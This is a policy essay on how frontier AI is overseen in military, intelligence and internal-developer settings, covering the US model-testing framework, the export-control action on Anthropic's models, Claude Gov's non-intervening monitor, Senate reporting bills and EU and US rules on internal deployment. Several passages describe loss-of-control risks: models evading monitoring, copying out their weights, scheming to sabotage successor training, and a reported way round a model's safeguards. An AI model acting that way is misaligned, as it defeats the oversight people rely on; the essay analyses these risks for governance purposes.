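The network of AI safety institutes is less formal. Governments launched it in November 2024 to share testing methods, and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no treaty, and therefore no treaty clause on defence, but it is limited by its members' weak powers. Some members work with defence bodies at home. The British institute has a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and in 2024 its American counterpart set up a testing task force that included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications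 and protects government networks. These institutes may know something about classified work, but they would need their governments' permission to share it with other members.

### The American framework for testing commercial models

In the United States, national-security agencies have also taken on part of the oversight of commercial AI. The June 2026 order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that houses America's counterpart to the safety institutes, has only a consulting role.

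The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", the organisations allowed to use a model early. The government would help choose these partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid the ordinary rulemaking process.

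On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to AI models without relying on a voluntary framework. It told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation.

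The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner's test had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Just Security noted it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

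The department soon began to ease the ban. A second letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, let listed organisations use Mythos 5 and restored access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions. The ban had also shut out cyber defenders among America's international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

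The government finished the voluntary framework at the end of July and kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process would receive the details, according to its sources, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in September. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The order contains no penalty for refusing to take part, but what happened in June gives developers a strong reason to cooperate.

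Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says the group wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies took part and what legal authority the government had for it. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

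Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index the government sent on 30 October. It lists 30 records, totalling 60 pages, all of which the government withheld in full. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

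### What a foreign reviewer could see of it

If the United States hosted a review modelled on the nuclear missions, the reviewers could read the executive order and the export regulations, and they would know that the NSA's director designates the covered models. But they would not know what score on the classified tests leads to designation, what a company agrees to when it joins the framework, or how many NSA staff work on it. Protect Democracy could not get even the legal analysis, which is normally the easiest part of a regulatory regime to examine.

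Enforcement would be nearly as difficult to review. The only prominent case is the June export control, and reviewers would want to see the letter, the evidence about Fable's safeguards and the reasons for lifting the ban. Most of what the public knows about these came from Anthropic, Sacks and press reports. Reviewers might also be unable to try the model themselves. Letting a foreign reviewer use Fable would have breached the June directive, and in October it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

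A review limited to civilian bodies would also exclude the NSA, because it is an intelligence agency. The team could interview staff at NIST and at the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, and might write an accurate and even favourable report on both, but that report would leave out the agency that decides which commercial models get special scrutiny. Unlike the hidden models in Arland, Fable is open to anyone in the United States, but the government's procedure for judging models like Fable is secret.

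The American framework is voluntary, but the government's influence extends beyond it. The Commerce Department had already forced two models off the market before the framework was complete, so American officials could not reasonably reply that there is no regulation to review. Because the models at issue are ordinary commercial products, a scope statement that omitted the NSA's role would mislead readers much more than the missing line about submarines in the British nuclear report.

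### The case for exemptions

The EU has the strongest justification for its exemption. Its founding treaty leaves national security to the member states alone, and Recital 24 cites that provision. According to the recital, public international law, which governs the use of lethal force, also suits military AI better than a law about products. If EU legislators had tried to regulate military AI, member states would have had good grounds to challenge them in court. But the treaty restricts only the EU, so France or Poland could pass its own law on military AI and appoint someone to enforce it, and peer reviewers could check whether it had.

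Armed forces also need freedom to operate. A unit under attack cannot wait for a regulator to approve a software update, and some military systems are built to do what civilian rules are meant to prevent, such as breaking into computers. Civilian standards can also make military equipment, such as submarine reactors, more dangerous.

This is a good argument for different rules, but not for exempting armed forces altogether. Even Britain's naval reactors are subject to rules close to those for civil reactors. Many military uses of AI are also not urgent. An army might use a model to sort job applications, and a broad reading of "defence purposes" would exempt that too. The American statute handles this better, because using a computer for routine administration generally doesn't make it a national security system.

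The argument for secrecy is harder to dismiss. If a test of hacking ability were published, attackers could learn which methods work, and developers could train their models to get the score they wanted. The NSA probably knows more about cyber-attacks than any civilian regulator, so there is a real case for letting it run the tests. Rivals could also learn a good deal about an army's abilities from a full list of its exempt systems.

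None of this requires a government to hide the existence of an exemption or the procedure for using it. Britain publishes records of its data-protection certificates without publishing the intelligence behind them. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, participants and legal authority, but not the test questions. The government says releasing the records could do "grave damage to national security". That may be true of some of them, but it is hard to see why it would be true of every line of a seven-page agreement that AI companies have already read. A federal judge can inspect withheld records in private and order their release. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on whether the government was entitled to withhold these records.

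## Frontier AI in armed forces and intelligence agencies, and who checks it

A civilian regulator may know a good deal about one military model and nothing about another, although legal exemptions treat all military AI alike. Arland's defence ministry might have bought a company's model and used it unchanged, paid for a version retrained for classified work, or trained its own. How much a civilian test can reveal about the ministry's model depends heavily on which of these it did.

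### Three kinds of military programme

If an army uses the same model as the public, civilian tests of dangerous capabilities still apply. A model that can break into computers in a regulator's test can also do so on a military network. Civilian tests of behaviour are less reliable, because behaviour depends on the task and the tools. A model that behaved well when answering customers' emails might behave differently with access to drone footage and a list of targets. Few civilian testers could supply these.

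Governments often want a modified model because commercial safeguards can block legitimate official work. In 2025 the ordinary version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until the company helped fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order also describes in unusual detail how a national-security model differs from the commercial one.

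That model is Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. Anthropic trains ordinary Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. Claude Gov keeps some of these protections, but its monitor cannot intervene. It only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

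A civilian test in which ordinary Claude refused to help with a cyber-attack would therefore reveal little about Claude Gov. Retraining can change a model further by giving it new skills or, as a side effect, weakening its refusals. After retraining, testers would also have to repeat any tests for *loss of control*, meaning that an AI system acts outside its operators' control, for instance by evading monitoring or copying itself to another computer.

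If a state trained its own model, a civilian regulator would have no test results for it and might not know it existed. Tests of commercial models trained with similar amounts of computing would give a rough idea of the model's abilities, but would show almost nothing about how its trainers had taught it to behave.

| Civilian test | Same model as the public uses | Retrained or reconfigured model | State-trained model |
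|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking | Applies | A rough guide, since retraining may add skills | No result |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Applies only if filters and instructions are unchanged | Mostly uninformative | No result |
| Loss of control | Partly applies; new tools and tasks can change behaviour | Testers need to repeat it | No result |
| Protection against theft of the model | Covers the company's computers, not the army's | Covers the company's computers, not the army's | No result |

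### The United States

The American military relies mainly on commercial models. GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). More than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors are eligible to use the platform.

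Officials have given conflicting figures for how many people use GenAI.mil. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official. Mazol's number may have been out of date, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total in early July. Even the lower figure is far higher than the roughly 80,000 people who, according to Mazol, used generative AI at the department when the second Trump administration began.

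The number of users is a poor guide to how much the models can do. One official told a reporter that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not build agents or work inside an inbox, although another official had said months earlier that staff had created 100,000 agents on it. If the complaint is right, the platform is less useful but probably safer, because a model without access to an inbox cannot send emails from it.

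It is hard to tell whether GenAI.mil's models are modified in ways that matter. The Pentagon promised that ChatGPT Mil would bring "a familiar commercial experience" to a product tailored to military needs. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls the new models "military-tuned". Neither account explains whether anyone retrained the models or only changed their settings, so a civilian regulator could not judge how far its test results applied to them.

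The classified networks are even harder to assess. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" on them before its dispute with Anthropic. On 10 September he said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The work on Maven, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and identifying targets, had moved months earlier. Maven has more than 100,000 users, according to an official quoted by Harper.

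In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on classified networks. Mazol said that frontier models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, some of which the government does not acknowledge. The military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict, with humans making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Outsiders cannot check how much time those humans had or how often they rejected a model's advice.

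### China, Britain and Israel

Evidence about other countries is thinner, and the examples below date from 2023 to 2025, so they may badly understate current use.

In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a model for military questions. They had built it by retraining an early version of Llama, which the American company Meta lets anyone download. Meta said its terms did not permit this use. ChatBIT was well behind the frontier, but it shows how an army can modify a model without the developer's help or knowledge. Chinese military procurement notices in 2025 also named models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are also free to download. The notices do not establish how widely Chinese forces use such models or whether they have modified them. The Central Military Commission sets the rules for the forces it commands,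 so it is not an independent check.

Britain has published more about its rules for military AI than about the models its forces use. A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapons in 2023. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued a directive on "dependable" AI, which requires each part of the organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. In September 2025 the ministry signed a contract with Google Cloud for an isolated system for sensitive work. None of this shows which frontier models British forces use on classified networks, or what tests those models have passed. The AI Security Institute, a civilian body, has a partnership with the ministry's science laboratory that may give it some view of them, but the extent is unclear.

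The clearest case of an intelligence agency training a model on its own secret data comes from Israel. The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the military's eavesdropping agency, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications in Arabic. The report did not establish how capable the finished model was or whether analysts relied on it. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft could enforce its terms of use because it ran the services itself, but it acted only after the press had reported mass surveillance.

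### Does any state train its own frontier model?

Some states have trained large models. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a public research model that was for a time among the strongest anyone could download. Unit 8200's model was a military project, but the reports do not show that it competed with the best commercial models.

The Pentagon, by contrast, now seems to buy models rather than build its own. Mazol described its earlier models, some from the Air Force's research laboratory, as "homebrew", and commercial models have largely replaced them. Buying is probably the sensible choice, because the leading companies have more specialists and release new models every few months.

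None of these programmes is known to have produced a frontier model, but a secret programme might not leave a public trace. A state could also pay a company to train a new model for the government alone. Outsiders would have trouble telling this apart from an ordinary cloud contract.

### Checks inside the American defence system

The Pentagon's internal checks focus on whether equipment works and whether an enemy could hack it, both of which commanders have good reason to care about. The checks focus much less on whether a model might deceive its own operators.

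The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, comes closest. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The policy addresses loss of control in a narrow sense, such as a weapon that attacks something its operators did not intend. It excludes cyber tools, an obvious use for a frontier model, and does not clearly cover a chatbot that recommends targets to an officer. Michael is one of the officials who approve development, as under secretary for research and engineering, but he also leads the rapid move to commercial AI, so he is hardly impartial.

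The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is more independent. Congress created the office in 1983 to test major systems under realistic conditions, and the director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. The office mostly tests whether equipment works, whether troops can use it and whether it would survive an attack. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. An office of that size would struggle to test several new frontier models a year on top of ships and aircraft.

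The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate waste, lawbreaking and failures to follow policy, but usually does so after the event. The law lets the defence secretary stop an investigation into sensitive operations or intelligence on national-security grounds, though Congress must be told. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious.

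The military does routinely check security, as ChatGPT Mil's approval shows. The OpenAI product went through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). All three companies' models on GenAI.mil have cleared "Impact Level 5", the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. That standard covers data protection, so a model could meet it and still ignore an instruction to stop.

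Congress's armed services and intelligence committees are the most independent check. They can see classified material and control budgets, and the secretary cannot dismiss their members. But they have few technical staff and no laboratory, so they depend largely on what the agencies tell them.

### The Senate bill of October 2026

A bill proposed by two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would give the Pentagon more information about the companies it buys from. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet other conditions, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards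 or acted without a prompt. They would have to report incidents such as the theft of a model within 72 hours and worrying behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was accurate and complete.

The bill mainly targets spies and thieves, as its title suggests. Banks has also promoted insider-threat reporting as part of the annual defence bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. The duty to report autonomous actions goes beyond espionage and theft, and would give the Pentagon regular evidence about loss of control.

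However, the evidence would come from the companies, which may not see what happens on a military network. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. If a model behaved well in the company's tests but badly on a classified system, the company might have nothing to report. The duty would also be owed only to the Pentagon, so an agency outside it, such as the CIA, would depend on the Pentagon to pass reports on.

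Gillibrand had introduced a more demanding bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on 2 June. It covers the military's own conduct as well as its suppliers'. Before the Pentagon used AI for high-consequence work, such as targeting or cyber operations, an under secretary or someone of similar rank would have to confirm in writing that the system had passed realistic tests. The system would also have to keep records for investigators and give operators a clear way to switch it off. The secretary would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before a new type of use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

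The June bill is also more explicit about loss of control. Companies would have to report deceptive behaviour, unauthorised autonomous action and any attempt by a model to copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). The secretary would have to tell Congress about any such incident within seven days, including any the department discovered itself. This would partly solve the problem of companies that cannot see military use.

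The bill's list of required tests is more conventional. It covers performance, reliability and resilience, including against an adversary, but does not mention deception or evasion of oversight. Those would usually be discovered only after somebody had noticed an incident. The bill also sends companies' reports first to the under secretary for research and engineering, the official in charge of adopting the technology. Other offices and Congress would receive them later.

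### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most contested limits on military AI in 2026 came from a company's contract rather than from any of these bodies. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon would choose and attack targets without a person's involvement. These terms were only a promise, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

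The Pentagon accepted the limits for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree and warned that he would otherwise declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy products out of government systems. He suggested he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March Hegseth formally applied the label.

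#### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and military commanders, not suppliers, should decide how to fight within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold "any veto power" over the department. Michael also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he said the episode raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

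Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. This concern is serious because a commander who has planned around a model cannot renegotiate its terms during an operation.

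#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also said that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully might do little to protect Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said it had never objected to particular military operations, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

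That offer weakens the case for the supply chain label. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, and nobody disputed its right to do so. The label went further by restricting what other contractors could do with Anthropic's products.

#### What the courts decided

Hegseth used two different laws, and the cases went to different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had at first relied on the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a back door. By the time of the ruling it had backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

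On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without bad motives. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon needs new versions. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges also worried that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

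On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The label remained in force in the meantime.

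#### Who sets the limits now

Neither ruling settled whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to control a weapon. In May, two of the appeals judges worried that AI is unpredictable, and one called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. The Pentagon could reduce it by thoroughly testing each new version from any supplier before installing it.

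Without Anthropic's contract, the limits on the Pentagon's use of AI come from existing law and the government's own policies. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 bars national-security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", according to the consultancy ML Strategies. The ban adds little protection against surveillance that the law already allows.

Gillibrand's June bill would put limits similar to Anthropic's into law. It would ban most autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as defending a base or ship against incoming attacks. It would also restrict the use of AI to track or profile people inside the United States, and prohibit its use to choose nuclear targets or launch a nuclear weapon. Congress has a better claim than a supplier to make such rules, whatever their merits, and a future defence secretary could not remove them by changing supplier.

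## How civilian AI laws treat models used only inside their developers

Limits in a contract or in the Pentagon's purchasing rules take effect when a developer supplies a model to somebody else, so they do not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own staff. Whether a civilian regulator can ask about such a model depends on how the law defines words such as "deploy" and "market", and the European and American definitions are very open to dispute.

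### Why internal use carries its own risks

A company's staff often use a different version of a model than the public does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that refusal training, filters and usage limits may be weaker or missing inside the company, partly because these safeguards tend to make a model less capable. Researchers commonly work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request.

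Internal models may also have permissions that public chatbots lack, such as reading and changing the company's code and starting training runs. If an internal model helps to build the next one, its mistakes can pass into a product that millions of people use. Stix and colleagues worry most about a *scheming* model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could interfere with the training of its successor or with the safety research meant to catch it. They also fear that a company whose AI rapidly improved itself could gain a dangerous amount of power before outsiders noticed.

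The report acknowledged that much of this was speculation in 2025, because companies published little about internal use. It did find that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Companies have since said more about using AI to build AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites Dario Amodei's statement that AI had generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and OpenAI's goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI announced that month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had met the goal.

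Testing a model just before release does little about the risks it poses before then. Crash tests suit cars because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model can harm other people before it has any customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 article from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue a goal nobody intended, for instance by copying itself out of the company's computers. The risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the model, even if nobody is using it. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use as well as before release.

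Internal use reduces the risk of misuse by strangers, because the users are employees whom the company knows and can monitor. A helpful-only model is therefore much less dangerous in an office than on a public website. But internal use does not reduce the risks of theft or of harm from the model's own behaviour.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act treats AI *systems* and general-purpose AI *models* differently. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. Under Article 2(1), the act covers a developer that places either a system or a model on the market. It also covers "putting into service", but only for systems.

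A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". So a company that builds a tool to sort job applications and uses it in its Paris office has put a system into service, even if it never sells the tool.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways in which the act could apply to a developer's internal systems:

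- the developer puts a system into service by making it available to its own staff in the EU;
- it places the system on the market, if "commercial activity" includes using something in one's own business, as it does in another EU regulation;
- its European offices or staff are "deployers", whom the act covers even if the developer is based elsewhere;
- it runs the system outside the EU, but its European staff use the output.

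The argument from "own use" is the strongest because it relies only on the ordinary meaning of the definition. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, also conclude that "putting into service" covers in-house use, even though they worry that the act will burden university researchers and so have no obvious reason to want a broad reading. The market argument is weaker. Pistillo concedes that it strains the natural meaning of the phrase and would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

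All four arguments require some connection with Europe, and most of the leading developers are American. A company in San Francisco could try to stay outside the act by keeping an internal system, and everything it produces, away from its European offices. A regulator might reply that code the system wrote ends up in products sold in Europe. The memorandum leaves open how courts will interpret "in the Union".

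### The EU's research exemptions

A *research exemption* is a legal clause that excludes research, testing or development from a law's scope. The AI Act has two that matter for internal deployment. Article 2(6) depends on the AI's purpose, and Article 2(8) depends on its stage of development.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might argue that a model which designs experiments and trains other models fits this exemption. But Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and a system used for product-oriented research comes under the act once it is in service. The act doesn't define either kind of research.

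Pistillo looks for definitions in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research can extend to full-scale production. The AI equivalent of scientific research might be training a small model to deceive in order to study deception. That model would be exempt, but one that makes the company's chips run more efficiently for the next training run would not.

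The memorandum recognises that the comparison with chemicals has limits. Scale is a poor test because some science is enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN. Purpose is a difficult test too, because a company might study a new training method out of curiosity and use it to build its next product two years later. The EU's data-protection law defines scientific research more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. Wernick and Meding call the research units of large companies a borderline case and report that some commentators would let a unit such as Google Health use the scientific exemption. Others have asked the European Commission for clearer guidance on the research exemptions, particularly for medical products.

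Even so, the word "sole" probably keeps the most important internal models outside the research exemption in Article 2(6). Engineers use a general-purpose model to write product code, answer questions and summarise meetings as well as to do research, and its developer usually intends to sell some version of it.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before anyone places the AI on the market or puts it into service. Suppose a developer tests a system in March, its engineers start relying on it in April, and it goes on sale in October. On Pistillo's reading, the exemption ends in April, because the engineers' use counts as putting the system into service. Wernick and Meding suggest that the clause seems to protect companies' internal research and development, as long as the product complies when they bring it to market. A developer could use that reading to argue that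 the exemption lasts until October.

The April date fits the text better, since "put into service" includes own use, but it would be hard to apply. Engineers often test a coding agent by giving it real work, and a system that one team tries out in March may be indispensable by May without anyone having decided to deploy it. The act also does not specify which activities count as development. To establish the date, a regulator would need the developer's internal records, which it might be able to demand only after showing that the exemption had ended.

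### The step from systems to models

These arguments concern systems, but the duties that matter most for frontier AI apply to models. The act's strictest rules for systems cover banned practices and high-risk uses such as hiring, law enforcement and border control. An agent that helps engineers train the next model would probably fall into neither group. A company that put such an agent into service could therefore come under the act but have few duties.

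The developer of a general-purpose model with *systemic risk* has many more duties. It must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A market ban would have little effect on a model that nobody sells, but a fine would still harm its developer.

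Pistillo relies on Recital 97 of the EU AI Act to bring internal models under these rules. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. This would cover nearly every useful internal model, because a model needs tools, permissions and some kind of interface before it can do much work. The memorandum adds that under any other reading, the act would oddly cover a company's internal systems if they were built on simpler, specialised models, but not if they were built on the most capable general-purpose ones.

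This is the weakest step in the argument that the law covers these models, because the next sentence of Recital 97 removes much of that coverage. The duties for models should "in any case not apply" to a developer's own model used in "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The memorandum quotes this exception in a footnote but does not explain why it would not apply.

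A model that screens job applicants affects their rights, so the exception does not apply. A model that writes code for its successor is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that the model is useful but not essential, since engineers could have written the same code more slowly. A regulator could answer that the company could not realistically produce its next model on time without AI. The recital does not explain how necessary a process must be to count as essential.

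Immediately after the exception, Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This is a better answer to the exception, and the memorandum does not use it. Because the statement follows the exception and gives the models' potential harm as the reason, the natural reading is that the exception does not cover frontier models. A developer's lawyer would probably argue that no obligation is "relevant" until the model reaches the market.

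That lawyer could also cite the binding text. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from its definition of a general-purpose model. The recital limits this exclusion to models whose *sole* purpose is such work, but the article omits "sole". The likely reply is that a model counts as being on the market once it is part of an internal system. That reply uses a recital to narrow an article, and Pistillo objects to a similar use of Recital 109, arguing that recitals cannot override articles. The EU's Court of Justice could still accept the reply as an interpretation of an unclear provision.

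The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover some internal use. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The guidelines also treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, however much its developer changes it later. The AI Office could therefore ask about a helpful-only version of a model already on sale in Europe.

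A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a new model will pass the computing threshold, which may be before training ends. The AI Office could therefore know about the model months before customers do. However, the Commission describes the duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that planned to keep a model in-house permanently might decide that it had nothing to report.

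The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the act. The advice is sound, but it does not show that the act covers such models. The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may clarify this, but in *AI must remain under human direction*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the act reaches.

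### Unclear scope in the American laws

American legislators have addressed internal use more directly. California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York adopted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The bill was still a proposal in January 2026, the date of Kwon and Casper's comparison. Later amendments may have changed some details of all three texts.

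Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws and in the EU's rules: unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with changing models, and regulators' lack of information. The state laws have the clearest scope. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and they require public transparency reports only for deployment. But they also require large frontier developers that use models internally to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. These developers must send the state confidential summaries of those assessments every quarter.

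A developer must review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". If 500 employees each ask a model one question a day, the use is widespread but fairly trivial. If two engineers leave 10,000 copies running experiments all weekend, the model does a great deal of work for very few users. A developer could reasonably call either case extensive, or neither.

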